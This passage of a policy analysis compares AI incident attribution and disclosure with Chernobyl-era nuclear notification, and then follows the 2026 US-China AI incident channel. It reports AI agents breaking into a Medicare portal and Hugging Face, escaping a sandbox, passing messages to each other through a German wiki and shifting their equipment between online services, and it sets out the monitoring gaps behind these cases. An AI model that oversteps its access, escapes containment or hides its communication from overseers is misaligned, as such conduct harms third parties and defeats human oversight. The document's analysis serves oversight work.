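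Another incident involved a US government website but no known Chinese operator. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from 14 October of models trying to get past checks on the US Environmental Protection Agency's website while taking public tests. The models were MiniMax and GLM, which have Chinese developers, and the American model Grok. The volunteer did not establish that any of them succeeded. GLM is openly available, so whoever was running it could have been in the United States. A Chinese-made model that misbehaves on an American computer is a product fault, and the Chinese government might not know about it.

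Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack against it. The company had first tried leading models from other providers, but their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. Sherman argues that this undermines the view that American AI is always good for US security and Chinese AI always bad. A ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face without the tool that worked. He accepts that such models could contain backdoors, and he considers the Chinese government's use of AI agents in cyberattacks a serious risk.

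Sherman's argument is persuasive on trade in AI models, but it does not establish a shared danger. Hugging Face benefited because GLM 5.2 was capable and openly available, and a French model with the same qualities would have worked just as well. The defence also did not require the two governments, or even the two companies, to cooperate.

The agent in the Medicare case was looking for medical spending figures, and Australia's status as an ally was irrelevant. An agent looking for data on Chinese hospitals might have tried a Chinese government server in the same way. Chinese AI agents could also reach American sites, so the danger is probably mutual, but neither government has yet had to explain such an accident to the other in public.

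## Whether AI harm can be seen from outside and traced to its source

Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout with its own instruments, whereas Australia learned of the Medicare break-in from an email sent by the company responsible. Like an AI failure, radiation can go unnoticed, because people cannot see, smell or taste it. Fallout became known in 1986 where someone had the right instruments and was willing to publish the readings, and some governments were not willing.

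### How governments revealed or hid the fallout

France's radiation protection service measured the Chernobyl cloud when it arrived and reported a rise in radioactivity, but said this had no significance for health. On 30 April 1986, a television weather forecast showed a stop sign at the French border. Rain had brought caesium down over eastern France and Corsica, yet on 6 May the agriculture ministry announced that distance had spared the country completely. That year, a group of citizens who distrusted the official figures founded their own radiation laboratory, CRIIRAD.

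The service's reassurance about health was better founded than the ministry's claim about the fallout, since UNSCEAR later found no persuasive evidence of radiation illness in the general population outside the three worst-affected Soviet republics. But the French public still received a false account of where the fallout had gone, even though France had instruments and readings.

Olga Kuchinskaya's *The Politics of Invisibility* (2014) examines a more serious case, in Belarus. People in contaminated villages could not sense the danger, so what they knew about it depended on measuring equipment, maps, medical research and the categories officials used. The danger became much more visible around 1989, when Soviet newspapers printed maps of the contamination and Belarusian politicians began to use Chernobyl against Moscow. Although much of the caesium was still there in the 1990s, the danger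 became less visible again as the government cut back research and monitoring and talked more about returning the land to normal use.

Kuchinskaya's argument shows that a government can make a danger less visible without reducing it if it controls the measurements. The argument is about public knowledge and does not prove that large numbers of illnesses went uncounted. In 1986 Moscow controlled what Soviet newspapers printed, but it had no control over the fallout measurements taken from filters in Sweden.

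### The nearest thing to a monitoring station

The Swedish filters ran all the time, belonged to a government that did not own the reactor, and had years of normal readings for comparison. No source of information about AI incidents has all three advantages. An AI agent leaves traces mainly on the computer that runs it and on the computers it accesses. Those traces can be far more detailed than anything on an air filter, but a foreign government usually has no right to look at them.

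The victim's own records are the closest equivalent. A web server normally logs the time of each request, the network address it came from, and what was requested. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own systems without OpenAI's help. Booth describes thousands of actions over a weekend, spread across many temporary virtual computers.

But someone has to read the logs and understand them. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 2 June a moderator of the German wiki noticed the pages that OpenAI's agents had been posting, but deleted them as spam without recognising the incident.

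Outside researchers worked out what the pages were. After the Hugging Face attack, four of them looked for signs of AI agents on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese model, what kinds of website agents might be able to write on, then searched the ones it suggested. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the activity went undetected until late August, about two months after it had peaked. The search worked because the agents had used public pages and nobody had erased all of them. It also depended on a few people deciding to look, which they did only after another incident had made the news.

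Researchers who have only public traces may also be unable to settle a dispute over what an AI did. In September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company's internal records might show what the agents were trying to do, but the researchers did not have them.

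Government institutes can see more detail, but in fewer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute could detect unauthorised actions in its tests because it ran the agents and had the full records. This is more like inspecting a reactor than sampling the air. An institute may discover that a model is prone to breaking into computer systems, but it will not learn from its own tests that another copy has broken into one elsewhere.

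The European Union has gone further by giving its officials legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the most powerful models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked, among other things, whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of.

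The developer has the best evidence. Its records can show what a person asked an agent to do, each command the agent ran, and often the reasoning it wrote down. They are useful only if the company looks at them. An OpenAI employee told Booth in July that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs.

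A company that finds an incident must then decide whether to disclose it. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) drew on new research and on people familiar with the matter. Some of those people said that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacked German wiki for weeks and kept it quiet, and that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted investigators who wanted to look more widely. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. But it accepted that its incident reporting had to improve, according to Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026).

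On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what falls under it. The reports add to what outsiders know, but they depend on the developer's good faith, just as news of Chernobyl would have depended on the Soviet government's if no country downwind had been able to detect the fallout.

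### Harm that would stay hidden

Some AI failures happen entirely inside the company, where no outside server would record them. An agent might tamper with a safety test, for example, or copy itself to another of the developer's own computers. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had been happening internally for a while. The day before OpenAI admitted that attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal system after a model got out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.

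Failures like these may hurt nobody, but other developers could learn from them. Chernobyl's managers could have learned from the 1975 Leningrad accident in the same way if the authorities had not kept it secret.

Slow harm is also hard to see, because it can be lost in normal variation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that small errors and biases can build up in systems that run for years in public services or infrastructure. Whether anyone notices depends largely on how common the harm already is. If a common illness kills an average of 10,000 people a year in a country, chance alone will often move the figure by 100 or so in either direction, so 50 extra deaths caused by a faulty medical model would not stand out. If the illness normally killed five people a year, the same 50 deaths would be obvious. Thyroid cancer is rare in children, which helped doctors notice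 the rise after Chernobyl. Many uses of AI, such as medical advice and hiring, have no clear background level of harm for comparison.

Other damage would be visible, but people would mistake it for ordinary crime. A company that loses customer data will usually look for a thief. In the Mexican case, investigators could describe what AI had done because they recovered the attacker's instructions. Without those, the theft might have looked like the work of a skilled human team. Police could similarly record an accidental break-in by an AI agent as an unsolved hacking case rather than an AI incident.

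### What companies must disclose

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. Booth summarises the threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage. Chernobyl would easily have met that threshold, and so would WannaCry. The Medicare breach, the German wiki and the Hugging Face attack would not, at least judged by the harm they caused.

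The text of SB 53 is somewhat broader than this summary, as it also covers a loss of control that causes any death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. Even so, Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth the bar was so high that companies would report only the most serious incidents. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final text. He was glad OpenAI had disclosed the attack anyway, but wrote that the law should require companies to do so.

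The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it could apply to much smaller accidents than the American laws do.

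A code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

*OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the wiki did not fit these categories neatly. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) includes the Commission's statement that it had received a report, but eleven days later Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. Perhaps the company sent something only once the story was public, and Euractiv did not count it. OpenAI did notify the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. It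 sent no formal report on RubyGems, which suggested to Euractiv that the company was interpreting its duty to report narrowly.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Constantin that this puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission could argue that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's network has clearly left the laboratory. But the drafters probably meant planned trials when they referred to real-world testing, and no court has decided whether an escape counts.

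The table sets these rules beside the nuclear one.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and some smaller losses of control | The developer | A California state office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage | The developer | A New York state office |
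| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | The developer | The EU's AI Office |
| Early Notification Convention | A release that could matter for safety in another country | The state where the accident happened | The IAEA and the countries at risk |

None of the three AI laws requires anyone to warn a foreign government simply because harm may reach it. The EU's comes closest in practice, because an American company that sells its models in Europe must report to officials in Brussels. The report helps Australia or China only if those officials choose to pass it on. The American laws require reports to state governments, which do not conduct foreign policy. The reporting thresholds in these laws depend on how large an incident is, regardless of where the damage falls, so an AI agent could break into a dozen foreign ministries without meeting them.

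### From the damage to a state

Suppose a government finds that something has broken into a hospital's computers. To hold another state responsible, it must establish four things, each with different evidence: that an AI agent did it, which model the agent was using, who was running the agent, and which state should have prevented the break-in.

Speed and scale can suggest that an agent is responsible, since it can perform thousands of actions without a break, but ordinary attack programs are fast too. An agent differs from them by adapting. It can read an error message and try a sensible response. Security researchers test for this with decoy computers called honeypots. They plant a written instruction that a conventional program would ignore but a language model might follow, and they measure how long the reply takes. The agents on the German wiki were easier to identify because they wrote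 to each other in ordinary sentences.

Identifying the model is harder from outside. Many account names on the wiki pointed to OpenAI, but anyone can choose a name, including someone who wants OpenAI blamed. A model's style and habits may suggest where it came from, but style is weak evidence on its own because models trained on each other's output can sound alike. The developer can identify the model much more reliably by searching its records for the same commands at the same times.

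If a model runs only on its developer's computers, identifying the model is almost enough to establish who was responsible for supervising it. Network addresses may confirm this, but they can also mislead. The agents in the Hugging Face attack moved the equipment they were using between online services, according to Booth, so the addresses in the logs would have pointed first to those services. The question of the source was settled when OpenAI came forward. European scientists traced the ruthenium cloud of 2017 to a region even though no one had come forward.

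The last step, tracing harm from a company to a state, depends on law as well as evidence. A government may be responsible for a break-in traced to a company if it directed the company or failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. The location of the company's head office is not enough to make the government responsible.

If investigators are 90 per cent sure of each of the four steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, they can be only about 66 per cent sure of the whole chain. That may be enough to justify a private phone call, but hardly sanctions against a rival.

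### When anyone can run the model

A reactor is at a fixed site known to the state that hosts it. Once a developer has published an AI model's files, however, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy in any country. Identifying the model then does little to identify who was using it. The developer has no record of what the copy did, and users can retrain it until it no longer behaves much like the original.

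If investigators traced an attack on an American hospital to a Chinese open model, the operator could be in Shanghai, Texas or anywhere else, because anyone can download the model. The same would be true of an attack on a Chinese hospital that used an American open model. A government that treated the origin of the model as the origin of the attack would often accuse the wrong country. Fallout does not create this problem, because a reactor cannot be downloaded and run in another country.

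A developer that publishes a model may still be partly responsible for harm the model later causes, but the law on this is unsettled. Tran imagines a South-East Asian company whose medical chatbot, built on an American open model, gives people wrong advice. The local company is easier to hold liable. It is unclear whether the American developer should share the blame, which might depend on whether the fault was in the original model or came from the company's changes.

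Theft has much the same effect as publication, since a stolen model also runs where its developer cannot see it. The evidence is therefore most useful for closed models running in their developers' own data centres. Most of the accidents of 2026 involved such models, so those accidents probably make attribution look easier than it will be.

### Telling an accident from an attack

Traces on a victim's computer show what an agent did, but seldom why. A spy and a misbehaving research agent may both look for a way in, copy a list of files and leave. Their targets can help investigators tell them apart. An agent asked about medical spending will probably try several sites that might hold the same figures and stop once it has them. An intruder that hides for months and collects military plans is more likely to have a human purpose behind it.

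Such patterns suggest an accident but don't prove one, because an intelligence service could copy them. It could even give an AI agent a harmless-looking task chosen to lead it through a rival's network. The best evidence of an accident is the developer's record of the original instruction, together with proof that the record is genuine.

A rough calculation shows how much that proof helps. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and its rival then says it was an accident. If the rival would say this after 90 per cent of real accidents, and as a cover story after 60 per cent of attacks, the government's estimate of the chance of an accident should rise only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the rival also sends records that it could forge convincingly in only 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent.

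These figures are invented, but they show why the incident channel between the United States and China would be more useful if warnings came with evidence. But records detailed enough to convince a rival may also reveal a company's methods or the weaknesses its agents have learned to exploit.

### The duty to prevent serious harm abroad

International law already has a general rule for harm that crosses borders, whatever technology causes it. In the smelter case of 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter it did not own. Malone draws two principles from the decision. A state can be responsible for pollution by private parties on its territory, and the victim must show material damage, not just that something crossed the border. The tribunal also required serious consequences and "clear and convincing evidence". The Stockholm Declaration of 1972 stated the duty more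 broadly, to cover harm from any activity within a state's jurisdiction or control.

Since then, lawyers have come to describe this mainly as a duty of care. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the United Nations, drafted articles requiring states to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad and to warn the countries at risk in an emergency. A government that makes and enforces sensible rules may have met this duty even if an accident happens.

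The 2001 articles fit AI imperfectly. They are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through "physical consequences". Harm from an AI agent that shut down a foreign power grid might qualify, but harm from one that read government files probably would not. Australia would also struggle to show material damage from the Medicare breach beyond the cost of investigating and repairing it. It could instead complain that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, but states disagree about when a cyber intrusion does that.

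It may also be unclear which state owes the duty when the developer, the operator and the data centre are in three different countries. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" in the Stockholm Declaration might cover all three states. A court would then have to decide how much each could reasonably have done to prevent the harm.

Whether a state knew of the danger also matters, as it did when the court held Albania responsible for the mines in its waters. The American government could plausibly reply that it did not know what OpenAI's agent had done in Australia. A domestic law requiring companies to report such incidents to the national government would weaken that excuse, and so could strengthen the state's duty to warn others.

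### Borrowing from nuclear liability

State responsibility is slow and political, so many lawyers prefer to let victims claim directly against whoever ran the dangerous activity. Two nuclear treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, work this way. Tran asks how much of the treaties' design would suit AI harm that crosses borders.

Under both treaties, the operator of a reactor has strict liability, meaning it pays for the damage whether or not it was at fault. Every claim goes to the operator, so victims do not have to work out whether the designer, the builder or a supplier made the mistake. Courts in the country where the accident happened generally hear the claims. The operator must carry insurance. Under the Paris regime, private insurance supplies at least €700 million, the operator's state at least €500 million, and the member states together at least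 €300 million, for a total of at least €1.5 billion.

Strict liability is attractive for AI because victims could rarely prove that a developer had been careless. They would need the developer's records, and perhaps an explanation of the model's behaviour that even the developer did not have. Channelling liability to one party would also spare victims from arguing over which company in a long chain had caused the fault.

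Tran doubts that channelling liability would transfer well to AI. A nuclear operator is usually a large company that controls its plant and can pay for insurance. The company that deploys an AI system may be a start-up with little money, using someone else's model that it has little power to fix. If liability goes to the model's developer instead, the developer may have to pay for uses it never knew about. Even in the nuclear case, Germany and Austria objected that channelling would let negligent suppliers escape liability.

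Other parts of the nuclear system would also fit AI badly. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and poorer countries might not be able to guarantee their share of the money. Property claims under the Paris Convention generally expire after ten years, and later amendments allow thirty for personal injury. Claims for slow harm could expire before anyone recognised it. Tran also asks why taxpayers should back a profitable private industry whose benefits to the public are less clear than those of vaccines or electricity.

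These objections are strongest for open models and long supply chains, and much weaker for an agent that its developer runs in its own data centre. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both the maker and the operator, knew which agent was responsible and could afford to pay. A treaty limited to cases like that could use the nuclear rules almost unchanged, but it would leave out the harms that are hardest to trace. It would also need the United States and China to join, and Tran expects their rivalry to make any agreement on liability difficult. The nuclear treaties had a similar gap in 1986, when the Soviet Union belonged to neither.

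### Which gaps better monitoring could close

Delay is probably the easiest problem to fix, because OpenAI's own computers recorded the Medicare break-in from the start. Automatic checks on every agent with internet access, including those in tests, could find such a break-in within hours. Round-the-clock contact points, like those for reactor accidents, would then speed up the warning.

Companies could also attach a digital signature to each request their agents make, so the operator of a foreign website would know at once whom to call. Criminals and spies would leave the signature out, but a warning system mainly needs to catch accidents by honest companies.

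Governments could build something closer to the Swedish filters by running decoy servers in many countries and sharing what they record. Over time, the records would show the normal level of agent activity, so a sudden rise would stand out. The decoys would detect only agents that visited them. For example, an agent looking for Australian medical statistics would have no reason to visit a decoy unless the decoy appeared to hold some.

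Better records would help a rival judge whether harm was intended. A developer could regularly send an independent body a short code calculated from its logs, without sending the logs themselves. If anyone later altered the logs, the code would no longer match them. A rival could then check that the evidence of an accident had not been written after the event, but not that the developer had recorded everything.

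None of this would work for a published model running on private computers, where no developer keeps logs and the operator does not want to be found. Monitoring would also miss slow harm unless someone had measured what was normal before the system came into use. And a government can reject good evidence, as Russia did over the ruthenium cloud.

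## What governments agreed after the AI incidents of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. By early December they had published no rules for using it. The agreement came about two months after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, while both governments were still competing hard in AI. The agreement tests whether a shared danger can outweigh competition, although no AI accident in either country is publicly known to have harmed the other.

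### A proposal made during trade talks

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He announced the idea on Sunday 20 September, after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to prepare for President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. Bessent compared AI to other cross-border activities and said the two leading AI powers needed to be more open with each other.

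Much of the meeting was about trade. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took part, and the two sides discussed which goods might get lower tariffs. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues and did not mention an alert system.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September, and each government then published its own account of the results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House as promising a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. China's foreign ministry also announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, according to *China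 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

The two accounts use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, but the Chinese ministry wrote of a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, unlike the researchers who warn about superintelligence. A break-in at a statistics portal by an AI agent would count as an SI incident only in the administration's sense. Trump said after a later meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

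Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Their paper came out just before the White House issued its account, but this still seems right, since the two governments released statements rather than a signed text. The governments did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

### Whether the November talks took place

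The negotiators left the details for later. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes people involved on the Chinese side as saying that time was very short in September and that they expected the November dialogue to take up specific questions. The commentary suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

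Nobody announced a date for the first meeting. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department responsible, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them. Either government would be able to alert the other directly to a serious incident. He also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

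A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's published summary did not list the subjects Bessent expected to cover.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Xinhua's account mentions neither such an agreement nor the incident channel.

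Bessent described a different result the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This extends a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers armed forces' deliberate use of AI and sets no rules for when either government should report an accident.

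The two leaders talked about AI in November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of the AI dialogue by early December. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for that month, in a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance it.

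Trade talks moved faster. The new US-China Board of Trade, which is meant to handle tariff cuts, met for the first time on 13 November, by video, the Chinese commerce ministry announced (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them another chance to settle the rules of the incident channel.

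### The channel beside the 1986 convention

The table compares the incident channel with the Early Notification Convention of 1986.

| | Early Notification Convention | US-China incident channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Open to all states, with the IAEA passing on warnings | The United States and China |
| Trigger | A radioactive release that could matter for safety in another state | Unsettled. The US proposed incidents that could affect national security |
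| Binding force | A treaty, without penalties | A political commitment in two separate statements |
| Content of a report | Cause, time, place, size and make-up of the release, weather, measurements and protective steps | Not published |
| Who receives it | Contact points that each state keeps open at all hours | Not published |
| Time from accident to text | 153 days from the explosion to adoption | No published text 149 days after the attack on Hugging Face began |

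The channel leaves out every foreign government that AI agents are known to have reached, so the governments with the most recent experience of such accidents are not involved. Australia is not a party, so the channel would not have directly helped it after the Medicare break-in. In 1986, the countries with the heaviest fallout outside the Soviet Union, such as Austria and Sweden, helped make the rules. However, a channel between two countries is easier to negotiate, and these two have most of the leading AI developers.

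Bessent's description in November was in one way broader than the nuclear rule. He spoke of a serious incident involving a country's own models, without requiring that the harm could cross a border. An American model that escaped from a test and damaged only American computers might qualify. China would then learn of a fault that its own developers' models might also have. The 1986 convention would not have required a country to report a reactor accident whose effects stayed within its borders.

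Governments moved faster after Chernobyl than after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, though the attack did far less harm and so gave them less reason to hurry. Within 25 days of the Chernobyl explosion, the IAEA's board had decided to call in experts to draft two treaties, and the experts had finished the drafts by day 111. The United States and China took 79 days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to announce that they would create a channel, and neither has named a group to write the channel's rules.

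Without a published threshold, governments would also find silence hard to interpret. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and China receives no warning. Chinese officials could not tell whether the American government thought the incident too small to report, was hiding an attack or had never heard of it. The American government might well not have heard, because companies report such incidents to state-level offices. Under the nuclear convention, by contrast, a government that detects a significant release from a neighbour and receives no warning knows that the neighbour has either broken the rules or failed to notice the release.

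### Radiological safety and national security

Like the 1986 convention, the American proposal sets no numerical threshold for what must be reported. But whether a nuclear accident must be reported depends on things scientists can measure, such as how much caesium has escaped and where the wind is taking it. Other countries can check these with their own instruments, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. A threat to national security can't be measured this way. Intelligence and defence officials would probably decide what counts as one, partly on secret information.

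This makes it harder to treat AI accidents as a technical problem rather than a security threat. A government can report a reactor leak as an engineering failure, but under a national security test, an AI warning could mean telling rivals that its own AI had endangered them or that its own defences had failed. Officials might delay the warning while they considered its political effect.

The test could also exclude most of the accidents seen so far. An agent that reads a few program files on a health statistics portal, or fills a German wiki with messages, hardly threatens national security. The 1986 convention left out small accidents too, but engineers could still discuss reactor safety between disasters through other IAEA programmes. American and Chinese officials would have few chances to practise using a channel reserved for national emergencies.

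Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the main unsettled question is who decides what counts as a serious threat. It reports that China wants equal treatment and does not want the United States to set the definition alone. Huxiu also noted in late September that Bessent was leading for the United States, while China had not clearly said who his counterpart would be.

A reasonable argument for a national security test is that the most dangerous mistake would be to treat an accident as an attack, and the people most likely to make that mistake work in defence and intelligence. The direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was openly a security measure, useful because each side could destroy the other. A channel for AI might need two levels, one for technical staff to exchange routine reports and one for senior officials to receive urgent warnings.

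The channel is closer to ordinary business because finance and trade officials discussed it. The memorandum on military crisis communications was a separate item. Trade talks provided a commercial forum, whereas the IAEA gave the superpowers a technical one in 1986. But AI experts would still have to write the definitions.

### Whether the incidents caused the agreement

The United States and China were discussing AI risks before the accidents of summer 2026. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about them. Two years later, at Trump and Xi's summit in Beijing, the delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent said on 14 May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting such models. OpenAI's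 agents broke into the Medicare portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July, so neither incident can explain why these talks began.

In May, Bessent was talking about criminals and terrorists who might misuse AI, but in September he proposed warnings about AI incidents. The incidents may explain the change, since in between the public had learned of the attack on Hugging Face, the messages on the German wiki and the latest Claude model to reach the open internet. This change is the best evidence that the accidents mattered. Governments responded to Chernobyl in a similar way, by turning the IAEA's existing guidelines into treaties, but the AI accidents have so far led only to a promise.

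The Medicare breach probably played little part. The Australian prime minister's office learned of it only about a day before Bessent made his proposal, and the public heard around the time of the White House meeting. The American government could have learned of it earlier from OpenAI, but nothing published suggests that it did.

Huxiu offers another cause, based on a CNN report of 18 September. In the spring, an analyst at the US military's Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process intelligence about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. American aircraft had taken off and special forces were ready to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

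Huxiu links this near miss to the channel mainly because Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN's report. Two days is very little time to prepare a diplomatic proposal, although officials might have known about the mistake for months. Neither government has confirmed a connection. If there was one, the fear of accidental war did more to bring about the channel than AI agents breaking into computers. The danger came from American officers acting on the chatbot's mistake, not from the chatbot attacking anything in China.

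AI companies were also warning about AI's dangers that month. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, and that another put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings. OpenAI's call came around the time of the American proposal or after it, so it may have supported the idea but probably did not inspire it.

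The American public was worried too. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 per cent thought development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought it was too slow. AP-NORC published its poll after the summit, so it shows public opinion at the time rather than a cause of the agreement.

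Such concern gave Trump a reason to show he was doing something about AI. It is less clear whether Xi faced similar pressure. Ipsos found in its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

Trade diplomacy may explain the timing best. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026 and needed results from each. China's list from the September summit had eight points, including trade, drug control and pandas. The leaders also extended a trade truce, and China agreed to buy American coal. A channel for warnings was easy to add because it didn't require either country to slow its AI development. In September, Trump accepted the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

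The incidents therefore probably influenced what the two governments agreed more than whether they talked. The governments met for trade talks, and the incidents gave them a reason to discuss warnings there. This fits the political explanation of 1986 better than the exposure explanation, since no serious harm had spread from one country to the other. Supporters of the exposure explanation could reply that governments can act on harm they expect, particularly after a near miss. But the agreement required so little that it is weak evidence for either explanation.

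### Competition in the same months

For much of 2026, American officials described a Chinese lead in AI as the greater danger. In June, Bessent called it America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September, less than two weeks before proposing the channel, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Trump told reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins."

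In May, Bessent said it was of the "utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead, and that its lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Under the exposure argument, China negotiates because an accident in either country could hurt both. If Bessent is right, China might lose interest in the talks as it catches up.

The gap between American and Chinese AI may already be narrow. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. With that lead, users would prefer the American model about 55 per cent of the time. The ranking dates from early in the year and does not measure every ability, but a narrow gap would make both governments more concerned about relative gains.

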